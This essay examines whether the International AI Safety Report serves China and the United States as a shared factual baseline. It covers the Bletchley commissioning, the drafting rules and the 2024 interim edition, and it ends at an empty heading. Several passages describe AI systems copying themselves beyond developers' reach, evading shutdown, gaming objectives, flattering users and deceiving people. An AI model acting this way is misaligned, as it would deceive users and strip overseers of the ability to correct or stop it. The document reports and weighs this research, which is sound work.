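# The International AI Safety Report as a Shared Assessment among Rival States

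## What a scientific assessment can do for rival governments

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage those risks. Britain commissioned it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of about thirty governments, including China and the United States. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and leads the more than thirty researchers who write it. Over a hundred experts contribute to an edition. The report includes no new experiments and recommends no policies.

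An interim version of the report appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. One edition a year is slow for this subject. In October 2025, Bengio wrote in the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that significant changes can come within months, sometimes weeks. Key Updates are short reports published between editions, and the second followed in November.

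Governments that agree on little else might at least reason from the same facts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that their work cannot resolve every uncertainty but can establish a "common baseline". Here, a shared baseline means an account of the facts that several governments use as the starting point for their own decisions and for talks with one another. Whether China and the United States have come to use the Safety Report this way is a separate question from whether its science is good.

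### The terms

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, whereas older systems had one specific function. A language model, for example, can summarise a paper, answer a legal question and write computer code. Of the twelve language systems that Bengio and colleagues list, five come from Chinese companies and three from American ones, which is why the Chinese and American governments matter most here. The term also covers AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt it to many different tasks.

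Loss of control is a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. In active loss of control, AI systems themselves undermine human control. For example, a system might copy itself to servers its developer can't reach and keep running after the developer tries to shut it down. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they no longer exercise control. A ministry might approve whatever its software proposes, for instance, because nobody on the staff could do the work without it.

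Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but either can occur without the other. The coin-collecting agent was misaligned but harmless, and a capable system could evade control because a person instructed it to.

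The definition of misalignment leaves open whether the intentions that count are those of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole. Beijing and Washington would probably choose differently, and a chatbot that one considered well aligned might look like a propaganda tool to the other. They have less reason to disagree about loss of control, because a system outside *anyone's* control is no more useful to the state that built it than to its rival. If the two governments can share an account of any AI risk, loss of control looks like a good candidate. But a government that thinks the scenario is fantasy would have no reason to accept this argument.

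### Who has the last word on the text

A scientific assessment is a review of existing research that experts write for governments. The best-known example comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body with 195 member states. Its scientists review the published literature in three working groups. Each group writes a report of more than a thousand pages, then condenses it into a summary for policymakers of about thirty pages. Government delegations meet for roughly five days and go through the summary line by line until they agree on the wording. They only "accept" the long report as a whole, which signifies, according to the IPCC (2024), that it presents a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of its subject.

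The scientists stay in the room to explain the evidence behind each sentence and judge whether a proposed change still fits the underlying report. In *The Politics of Approval*, Hughes (2024) used interviews and observation of these sessions to show that the scientists' role limits what delegations can do to the text, but does not always stop sentences from becoming vaguer or disappearing.

Delegations have good reason to try to influence the approved wording, because it is later used in climate negotiations. When governments reviewed the first assessment in 1990, the American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, and the Soviet delegation wanted more caveats and a mention of possible benefits to agriculture. In its comments on the draft 2014 summary on cutting emissions, the Chinese government complained that the draft focused too much on the years 2000 to 2010 and neglected the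 longer record and emissions per person. Another government complained that the same draft omitted the role of Asian coal in rising emissions. Each government wanted the facts that would help it when countries divided up the burden.

The procedure can make it awkward for a government to dismiss a sentence as somebody else's opinion, because the government has argued over that sentence and then agreed to it. In September 2013, for example, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected to a passage on cumulative emissions, which supports the idea that the world has a fixed carbon budget. *Changing climate change*, a study of how that idea entered the IPCC's work, reports that the passage was among the most controversial in the summary and the last to be approved.

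By contrast, Bengio and the writing team have full discretion over the Safety Report's content. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated people to the Expert Advisory Panel for the 2026 edition, and these nominees gave "technical feedback only". The writers consider the comments and use those they find appropriate. Governments do not meet to approve the text, and the report carries a disclaimer at the front that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

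This freedom makes the report faster to produce. The 2026 edition came out in February and draws on evidence published before December 2025, whereas *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) estimates that an IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. The freedom also makes the report more credible to scientists, because they can read a hedge in the text as the writers' own doubt rather than a delegation's request. Bengio could also bring in people who disagree with one another. The senior advisers to the 2026 edition included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of such forecasts, along with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

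The report's credibility with scientists still has limits under this design. Much of the newest work on AI appears without peer review, and companies keep much of the relevant data private. Pouget and colleagues also note that the British government set the procedures on its own. Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute serve in the secretariat. None of this shows that anyone distorted the findings, and the British government denies any government or industry influence over the content on its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. But a government that wanted a reason to distrust the report could easily cite these facts.

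The larger drawback is that states are less committed to the report, because no government has agreed to any sentence in it. The IPCC's slow procedure has helped secure commitment from states. Its work underpinned both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, as *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* recounts. But the procedure has also drawn accusations that the IPCC made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Government endorsement doesn't protect an assessment from ordinary mistakes either. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within 25 years. According to *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, this was one of the events that led the IPCC to set up a task force to restore its credibility.

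Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested an intermediate design in which independent experts would draft a yearly text for a council of forty states. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority. A single government could then record its objection without holding up the others. They expected that the support of member states, which the Safety Report lacks, would give the text more influence on policy.

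### Receiving, believing, acting

Suppose American officials have private evidence that an advanced system could slip out of its developer's control, and they propose a joint limit on some kind of training. A Chinese official cannot tell whether the warning is sincere or an attempt to slow China down, and the Americans do not know whether Beijing has seen anything similar. With a public report that both governments requested, each side would learn the finding and know that the other had received it, so neither could plausibly plead ignorance later or accuse the other of inventing the danger. Journal articles already do some of this, since both sides can read them, but a joint request also makes each government an official recipient. A government that supported the commission and sent an expert to comment on the drafts cannot easily claim to have missed the result. Britain also published the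 executive summary of the 2025 edition in Chinese and Russian, among other languages. It is hard to know in advance how much all this would help in a real negotiation.

A shared assessment is worth less than agreement. Pouget and colleagues describe shared scientific understanding as a precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks, but add that it does not guarantee cooperation. A government may disbelieve a finding because it distrusts the writers or because the evidence comes from laboratory tests and theoretical argument. On loss of control, the 2026 edition records that some experts consider such scenarios implausible while others think them likely enough to deserve attention, so two governments can quote the text accurately and believe opposite things.

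Sometimes an assessment's findings do not reach a country's legislators. British officials help approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but the members of parliament who vote on the budget do not sit in those sessions. The survey paper *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions* reports that MPs underestimate how soon global emissions have to peak.

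Believing in a danger does not settle what to do about it, either. A government that takes loss of control seriously may expect its rival to keep developing AI anyway, so that stopping alone would give up the lead and remove only part of the danger. It might even speed up because it thinks it would be more careful than its rival. Knowing that the other side also sees the danger helps if each would hold back provided the other did, but it changes very little if one of them prefers to race whatever the other does.

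### What a government's name on the Safety Report means

It is easy to read too much into a country's association with the Safety Report, because a government can do five quite different things.

- It can support the commission. The governments at Bletchley Park agreed that the report should exist, and none of them promised to accept what it would contain.
- It can nominate an expert. Australia's nominee for the 2026 edition was Liming Zhu of CSIRO, the national science agency. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, on its page *International AI safety report 2026* (updated 2026), names him and attributes the text to independent experts.
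- It can back an edition, meaning that it associates itself with the edition in public through a place on the panel's list. The chair's office uses the word in its press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), where it calls the edition "backed by" the panel. China is on the 2026 list and the United States is not.
- It can accept a finding, by stating in its own name that the finding is true. The IPCC has a formal step called acceptance, though it covers a report as a whole. The Safety Report has no such step, so the evidence has to come from speeches, strategies and official statements.
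- It can act on a finding, with a law, a budget, a testing requirement or an offer to a rival.

None of these guarantees the next. A government can even approve a text and still reject its findings. *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018) cites a Third World Network update reporting that governments adopted the IPCC's summary on 1.5°C of warming in Songdo, South Korea, in October 2018, while the United States refused to endorse the findings. Conversely, a government might stay off the panel's list and still write rules about a risk that Bengio's team described.

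### Four tests of a shared baseline

A government's backing of the report is the easiest of the five signs to observe, but it is weak evidence of how that government reasons. The other four would be stronger evidence, though they differ a good deal in what they would prove.

1. China and the United States name the Safety Report in joint texts, such as a summit declaration that both sign. This is the cheapest test to pass. A sentence that "welcomes" the report commits nobody to any finding in it, although a refusal to allow even that sentence would be informative.
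2. Both governments officially say the same about loss of control. The wording may differ, but the substance has to match: whether it could happen, how bad it would be and what would bring it closer. A match would be strong evidence of a common view and rather weak evidence of the Safety Report's influence, since each government may have listened to its own scientists.
3. Findings or categories from the Safety Report enter national rules, for instance through a requirement that developers test their models for the capabilities that loss of control would take. Categories travel more easily than findings. A regulator can borrow the term "loss of control" without taking any view of its likelihood, and may have borrowed it from somewhere else.
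4. Officials use the Safety Report in bilateral talks. Climate diplomacy offers a precedent of sorts. Hughes describes how a figure from an IPCC assessment, which divided emission cuts between developed and developing countries, shaped the discussion at the UN talks in Bali even though negotiators finally rejected its approach. Passing this test would come closest to showing a shared baseline at work. It is also the hardest to check, because governments hold such talks in private and a public statement that leaves out the Safety Report does not prove that nobody brought it to the table.

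## How the report was commissioned at Bletchley Park in November 2023

Politicians had been proposing an AI equivalent of the UN's climate panel for five years when Britain commissioned the Safety Report. In June 2018, Justin Trudeau of Canada and Emmanuel Macron of France announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Under the mandate Trudeau published, the panel would write assessments at its members' request and guide the responsible adoption of AI. Its suggested themes included privacy, human rights and the future of work, but not catastrophic accidents.

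In December 2018, Trudeau said that the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, would set up the panel on the model of the IPCC, but the United States delayed the project. A little over a year later, WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported that every other member supported it. The United States agreed to join in May 2020, by which time the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI. According to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), American officials had apparently concluded that staying out would leave China with too much influence.

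The idea returned in 2023 with more emphasis on danger. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a global panel like the IPCC and cited a warning by AI experts about the "risk of extinction from AI" (ANSA, 2023). On 19 October, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, made a similar proposal with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman (2023) argued that lawmakers did not understand what they were trying to regulate. He and Schmidt wanted an International Panel on AI Safety that would do no research of its own and propose no policies, which they thought would keep it free of conflicts of interest.

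On 27 October, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. They wanted the panel to concentrate on safety and security, have its own stable funding, and protect companies' intellectual property so that the companies would share detailed information. At least two of the seven authors, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ran companies whose products the panel would have assessed. Like the proposed panel, the report that Britain commissioned a week later had a narrow scope and gave no policy advice, but a British government department ran its secretariat.

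### Sunak's proposal and the invitation to China

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced his own plan on 26 October, six days before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said that governments had no shared understanding of the risks and could not hope to work together without one. He said he would propose a "truly global expert panel", inspired by the IPCC, to publish a State of AI Science report. The countries and organisations at the summit would nominate its members.

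Sunak described loss of control as a danger in "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He told people not to lose sleep over it and acknowledged that some experts think it will never happen. He argued for acting anyway because, he said, the consequences would be incredibly serious and many of the biggest developers were themselves warning about it.

The invitation to China was already in dispute. The Financial Times reported that British officials had at first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries". Relations with Beijing were also poor, and the Independent mentioned a recent row over the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly defended the invitation, saying Britain could not keep its public safe from AI while excluding one of the leading powers in the field.

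GovAI's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* records a more tactical argument for inviting China, made by several experts at a workshop before the summit. They saw a brief chance to include China, since the OECD and the G7 would probably hold important discussions without it, and Beijing would be more inclined to reject principles that Western states had begun drafting on their own. One attendee did not think China should attend.

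Some of the criticism came from Sunak's own party, as Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted. Liz Truss, his predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation to China. She wrote in a letter, quoted in City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules*, that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person would expect it to honour anything agreed at such a summit. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, answered in City AM's *UK minister* that the talks would cover only safety and that Britain would not want to share advances in AI with anybody but its allies.

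Truss had a fair point about any deal that depended on Chinese promises, but it applies much less to a review of published research, which requires no promises from China and gives it very little to steal. I would guess this is part of why the report was easier to agree on than other things at the summit.

### The Declaration's words on control

On 1 November, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. The UK government published the final text as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, the governments accept that substantial risks may arise from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that the most significant capabilities of frontier models could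 lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

The two governments conceded a fair amount by agreeing to this, given that their companies compete to build such models. Misuse is an easy danger to admit because the blame falls on a terrorist or a criminal, but an unintended problem of control lies in the technology and could arise in a system that an American or Chinese company had built with good intentions. Both governments also accepted that nobody fully understands what frontier models can do, and that a catastrophe could happen without anyone intending it.

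But "issues of control" is vague enough to cover both a chatbot that ignores its instructions and a system that evades shutdown. The governments also do not connect these issues to the worst outcomes, so an official could accept both passages while believing that control problems will be minor and that any catastrophe will come from an accident with a biological tool. Between the two passages, the governments name cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They give no probability or date, do not say whose intent counts as "human intent", and do not mention passive loss of control.

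An earlier draft was more specific. The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023) reported on a leaked version in which AI systems could "seek to increase their own influence" and "reduce human control". This comes close to describing active loss of control, and the final text has no similar account of how AI systems themselves might cause catastrophe. The warning of catastrophe survived almost unchanged. The draft referred to "significant, even catastrophic, harm", according to Gulf News' *UK pushes to label AI as capable of 'catastrophic harm'*. The negotiators replaced "significant" with "serious". The press reports on the leak do not identify who wanted the changes, so they give no basis for attributing them to Beijing or Washington.

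A commenter on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that the declaration stops short of alluding to an AI takeover, but still graded its wording "maybe B+".

In the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), British officials wrote that participants had recognised misuse, "loss of control" and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing". However, Britain issued the summary on its own authority as chair, and the participants included companies, academics and civil society groups. The summary is therefore decent evidence that people at Bletchley Park talked about loss of control, but poor evidence that the Chinese or American government considered it pressing.

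### What the Americans and the Chinese said

In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023), the American commerce secretary, used language close to the Declaration's. She attributed the dangers of the most advanced AI to misuse and to the risk that systems "may not operate as we intend". She recalled that the superpowers had cooperated in the nuclear age, and said countries could seek global solutions even while competing vigorously. Most of her speech was about American measures, including a new AI Safety Institute that would work with Britain's.

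Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the American embassy in London the same day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) gave cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons as her examples of existential threats. She then asked whether it isn't also existential for an old man when he loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. According to a background note from the White House (2023), she aimed to urge other countries to address the full spectrum of risk, including harms already happening. She did not mention AI systems escaping control. She called for "a common set of understandings among nations", which sounds much like a shared baseline, but moved straight on to rules and norms that America would develop with "allies and partners".

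China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters that he said all countries, whatever their size, have equal rights to develop and use AI, and that he called for the technology to be released as open source. The United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips at the time, so his claim about equal rights was probably aimed at Washington. He also said that humans must control AI, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that the Chinese delegation said AI governance affects the fate of all humanity. The delegation asked for more representation of developing countries and promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched two weeks earlier.

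None of this explains why either government supported the scientific report, which Raimondo and Harris did not mention in their speeches. The governments' reasons for attending are clearer. The Biden administration had issued an executive order on AI that week and wanted other countries to adopt its broad definition of AI safety. China wanted a governance framework with "broad consensus", in the words of the state broadcaster CGTN (2023), and Bletchley Park let it address governments that often discussed AI without it. A review of existing research interfered with neither aim, and both governments may well have agreed to it without much thought.

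### "Agreed to support", "welcomed", "commissioned", "mandated"

The Declaration includes the aim of "building a shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks but does not mention the Safety Report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) announced the report a day later. It is a statement by the summit's chair, so it gives Britain's account of what the others had agreed. It lists the EU and 29 countries, one country more than the Declaration, because it includes Mexico.

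In his speech, Sunak had proposed that a panel of national nominees publish the report. Under the later statement, Bengio and a group of academics would produce it, and the nominees would only advise them.

According to the statement, the countries "agreed to support the development" of the report. They promised only to help produce it, so a government could keep the promise and still ignore the finished report. The help was also modest. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, said that every country had committed to nominate experts, while Britain would set up the secretariat.

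The language in the Chair's Summary is even weaker in one place, where all the countries "welcomed the UK's initiative", which a government can do without contributing anything to it. Elsewhere, the digital ministers "commit to working together" on the report, which is a real commitment, but again only to the effort.

The texts of November 2023 describe only Britain, or its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as commissioning the report. The government that commissions a report chooses who will lead it and is answerable for getting it done. British officials blurred this slightly in the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, whose summary line says countries "have agreed" that Bengio will lead. A week later, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers returned to the earlier division and told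 Parliament that the countries had welcomed the report Britain had commissioned.

Later descriptions of the report used stronger verbs for the countries' role. In May 2024 the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* described the interim version as research "supported by over 30 nations". In January 2025 its *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* described the first full edition as "mandated by more than 30 countries including France, China and the United States". Bengio and colleagues use the same verb in the abstract of the 2026 edition, where they attribute the mandate to the nations attending the Bletchley summit.

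In an international organisation, a mandate normally means that the members assign a task and expect to receive the result, which makes the result awkward for them to ignore. The governments at Bletchley Park only agreed that a report Britain was commissioning should exist, and offered some help. "Mandated" is defensible if it means only that they authorised the project, but misleading if it suggests that China and the United States set the questions or undertook to consider the answers. In the January 2025 release, British officials cited no later decision that would justify the stronger word. The number of countries given is also odd, since the 2023 list had only 29 countries and the EU.

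Donald Trump had returned to office nine days before the report's release, and the American support that British officials cited had come from his predecessor, Joe Biden.

### The agreement without China

On 2 November, a smaller group made another agreement about testing AI models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten countries and the EU: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France, Germany and Italy. It also names ten companies, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No Chinese company is on the list, although Reuters had reported that Alibaba and Tencent would join Wu's delegation.

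These governments said only that they planned to invest in their own ability to test models, work towards shared methods and, where it was safe, share results with countries that would use the models. But testing touches on national security and company secrets, and the participants spoke of cooperating with governments that had "aligned interests". The same ten countries and the EU returned to this work in May 2024, in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

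It is unclear what happened with China that day. Wu did not appear in the official photograph, and Britain did not list him among the participants. His ministry said the next day that he had attended the ministerial meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, but declined to say why China had not agreed to the testing plan. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had said beforehand that some sessions were for like-minded countries and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. Reuters also raised protocol as a possible reason, since Wu was junior to the others in the room. India, Brazil and most of the other countries at the summit were also missing from the testing statement, so China's absence alone does not show that it refused. It does show that the United States and China's joint action extended to supporting a summary of public research but not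 to testing, where Washington reserved cooperation for its partners.

### An achievement that cost very little

Sunak regarded the Chinese signature on the Declaration as a vindication. He recalled that some people had said Britain should not invite China, and others that it would never get an agreement, and said that "both were wrong." The Carnegie Endowment (2024) later called the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct" and the results "powerful". Carnegie was not a neutral observer, because its staff had helped the British government behind the scenes (Carnegie Endowment, 2023), but others with no such role were also impressed. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, saw international consensus that frontier AI carries significant risks. Analysts who spoke to the South China Morning Post for Sim, in *AI deal shows China and US can work together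 on tech regulation*, hoped that the two countries could put their differences aside, and one thought that AI and climate change could both help to steady relations.

Critics objected that the declaration imposed no obligations. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* described it as a letter of intent and complained of a clear lack of steps towards regulation. The criticism also applies to the scientific report. Governments that supported the report did not have to change any law, restrain any company or accept any finding, and Britain did most of the work.

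The critics are right that the agreement asked little of governments. I don't think this makes the achievement worthless, because a more demanding project would probably have lost either China or the United States, the two governments that mattered most. They had shared no comparable scientific review of AI risk before November 2023, when both agreed to help with one. But because they committed to so little, their agreement reveals little about what either government believed. Leaving was also easy, since the texts from Bletchley Park didn't oblige any country to nominate an expert for a second edition.

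## The rules, the government nominees and the interim report in 2024

Thirty countries, including China and the United States, each nominated an expert. On 1 February 2024, Bengio and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, announced an Expert Advisory Panel of these thirty people plus one nominee each from the European Union and the United Nations. Bengio said in the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing", but the rules Britain published the same day gave them a smaller role than that.

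### Who drafts, who comments and who decides

The rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) applied to both an interim and a full version of the report.

1. Bengio sets the scope and chooses the writers. He also chooses senior advisers to guide them.
2. The writers draft the text. They may cite papers without peer review, but they have to acknowledge the limits of the evidence. They also have to state where experts agree, where they disagree and why.
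3. The Expert Advisory Panel meets at least twice, with Bengio in the chair, and comments on drafts.
4. The secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits.
5. If panel members disagree about the content, Bengio and the secretariat try to bring them to a consensus. If they fail, Bengio decides.
6. The panel receives a near-final version. Members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

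The rules let a government disagree in print through its nominee. When published researchers disagreed about loss of control, the writers had to report the dispute in the body of the text. An objection went into a note if an official merely disliked the passage and could not persuade Bengio.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists 16 writers and 26 senior advisers. One of the writers worked at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and another at Concordia AI in Beijing. Yao and Zhang of Tsinghua University were already senior advisers. So the Chinese contribution did not depend entirely on the government's nominee.

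The secretariat was based in Britain's AI Safety Institute, a new state body that studied the risks of advanced models. Most of the secretariat's work was administrative, but it also advised Bengio on whom to recruit as writers and how to make the text suitable for policymakers, which gave British officials at least some chance to influence the report. Bengio wrote in his foreword that the British government had agreed to the scientists' complete independence. One member of the secretariat, Benjamin Prud'homme, came from Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal.

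### A professor and an official

Governments followed no common practice in choosing their nominees. China nominated Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the United States nominated Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce. Brazil and Chile chose academics, Kenya and Singapore chose officials, and Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, even though Bengio had excluded input from private companies to avoid conflicts of interest.

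The Academy is a state institution, but a professor there does not make AI policy, and no Chinese ministry had to endorse Zeng's comments. He was pleased with the interim version, and said in the UK government's press release for it that the writers had incorporated his major suggestions from the beginning. This is good evidence that a Chinese scientist influenced the text and thought well of it, but very weak evidence about the ministries that would have had to act on the report.

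Khan was much closer to policy. His department housed the American AI Safety Institute and administered the export controls on advanced chips, so he could take the findings directly to decision-makers. But an official also has his department's interests to consider, and a suspicious reader in Beijing might have wondered whether his comments were more about chips than science. The press release quotes several American professors but not Khan.

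The American seat seems to have belonged more to the Commerce Department than to Khan. The panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, has Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer, in Khan's place and still has Zeng for China. Members are expected to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the same notice. Zeng had more time to learn the subject and the process, but Khan and Warren probably had easier access to a minister.

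### What the interim edition covered

Britain published the interim edition on 17 May 2024, about six months after the Bletchley Park AI summit and four days before the next one, in Seoul. Bengio and the writers limited it to general-purpose AI at least as capable as the best models of the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. They left out most of what they called narrow AI, such as software that only screens job applicants. They also left out the benefits of AI, and military uses such as autonomous weapons, which they said other forums covered.

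The interim report sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as unemployment. Loss of control came under malfunctions, along with biased outputs and products that do not work as advertised, and took up about three pages.

The interim report defined loss of control slightly differently from the later report. The term meant future scenarios in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if it becomes clear that the agents are causing harm. An agent is a system that acts in the world, plans ahead and pursues goals with little human oversight. The interim report did not yet separate active from passive loss of control, but it included both mechanisms. The writers expected such scenarios to arise from pressure to delegate decisions as well as from weak methods of steering AI systems.

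Experts broadly agreed that the systems of 2024 posed no significant risk of this kind because their capabilities were too limited. The systems could write short computer programs, but most experts thought they could not develop entirely novel complex ideas, and the agents built on them were rudimentary. Experts disagreed about future systems and how soon they would arrive, since some expected slow progress and others expected rapid or extremely rapid progress. If trends continued, some models would be trained by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times as much computing power as the largest models published in 2023.

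### The case for worrying, and the case against

The best-supported reason for concern was that AI systems "game" their objectives. A developer rewards a system for a measurable result, and the system finds a way to get the reward that the developer did not intend. Chatbots, for example, learned to shift their stated views towards the user's, whether or not those views were true, because users rated agreement highly. A more capable system can find more such tricks. In a few case studies, AI systems had learned to create false beliefs in others without instructions to do so, because it helped them reach a goal.

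Mathematical work extended this worry. An agent that plans well can usually pursue almost any goal better with more resources, and it cannot finish its task if somebody switches it off. It therefore has a reason to accumulate resources, interfere with oversight and avoid shutdown, even though nobody gave it those aims. Several models of idealised agents produce this result for a wide range of goals.

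Other reasons had more to do with people. Companies may save money by automating decisions even where it is unwise, and staff who rely on an agent find it harder to check the agent's work. Governments, armies and courts might hand over important decisions too. Some people had also said they wanted to build uncontrolled agents.

However, the interim report pointed out that most of the mathematical results assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over their systems' goals. Some philosophical work disputes that even a random goal would lead to all of these behaviours. The report judged the evidence for such behaviour under realistic conditions to be weak, since it consisted of one mathematical finding and some early experiments. It also noted that some of the more capable recent systems had been easier to control than their predecessors because of better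 tools for training and oversight. Some researchers thought there had been little progress towards the kind of AI that others feared.

The objection about random goals considerably weakens the mathematical argument. It does less to weaken the evidence of gaming, because in those cases developers chose the objective and still got behaviour they had not wanted. In 2024 it was still unclear whether flattery in a chatbot had much to do with resisting shutdown in an agent.

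The writers also argued that permanently losing control of a system need not be catastrophic. They compared it to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. The comparison is fair but limited, because a virus doesn't plan, and the worrying scenarios involve agents that treat people as obstacles. They described those scenarios too, and called them hypothetical.

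### How it reported the split among experts

The interim report describes three views among experts on loss of control over AI. Some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The report does not estimate how many experts held each view or give a probability of its own. It says the dispute was hard to settle because there was no agreed method for assessing the likelihood. It mentions that several hundred AI researchers had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but notes that the statement does not explicitly refer to loss of control and that opinions cannot replace research.

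This was probably an honest description of the field, and an official could use it to support almost any policy. Sunak's view before Bletchley, that the danger was unlikely but too serious to ignore, fits the third position, and a minister who wanted to do nothing could cite the first.

The interim report said that if the risk turned out to be large, dealing with it could require fundamental progress in AI safety research, and that it was unclear whether this would take many years of preparation. A government that waited for the experts to agree might therefore begin too late, though the report did not draw that conclusion.

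The UK government's web page for the interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, is less careful than the report's text. It says that experts have different views on the risk of humanity losing control over AI, but omits their agreement that the AI systems of the time did not pose this risk.

### The Irish dissent

One panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the national research funder, used the right to have a disagreement noted. He was concerned that the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future of AI as open, but thought that its language could suggest a bleak outlook no matter what anyone did, and that policymakers might then take it less seriously.

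In a second entry he asked for more on how generative AI affects the information people receive, education and democratic processes. He also wanted future editions to include the range of possible regulation and assessments of human rights, whose absence he considered a significant omission. Covering regulation was in some tension with the rule of neutrality on policy, although the writers could have described regulatory options without recommending one. Seoighe may also have been speaking for others, since in Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025) he described his role as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts.

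Neither entry disputes the account of loss of control, and neither Zeng nor Khan recorded any disagreement. This is weak evidence of agreement, since people on either side of the dispute could accept a fair description of that dispute.

### Geneva, three days too early

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, three days before the interim edition came out. Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold such talks when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), one purpose was to exchange views on how each government understood AI. A shared account of the evidence should have helped them do this.

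The Commerce Department, where Khan worked, took part in the talks, as did China's Ministry of Science and Technology, which had represented China at Bletchley Park. Some delegates might therefore have known about the drafts, but neither government mentioned the Safety Report in its summary. In its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the White House described a candid discussion of each side's approach to AI safety and said the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. In its own summary, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, the Chinese foreign ministry called for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI and objected to American restrictions.

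Both governments recognised in general terms that AI brings risks as well as opportunities. Neither summary mentions systems escaping human control. The delegates may have discussed the topic in private, but nothing in the published record suggests that they compared evidence on it.

### Who signed what in Seoul

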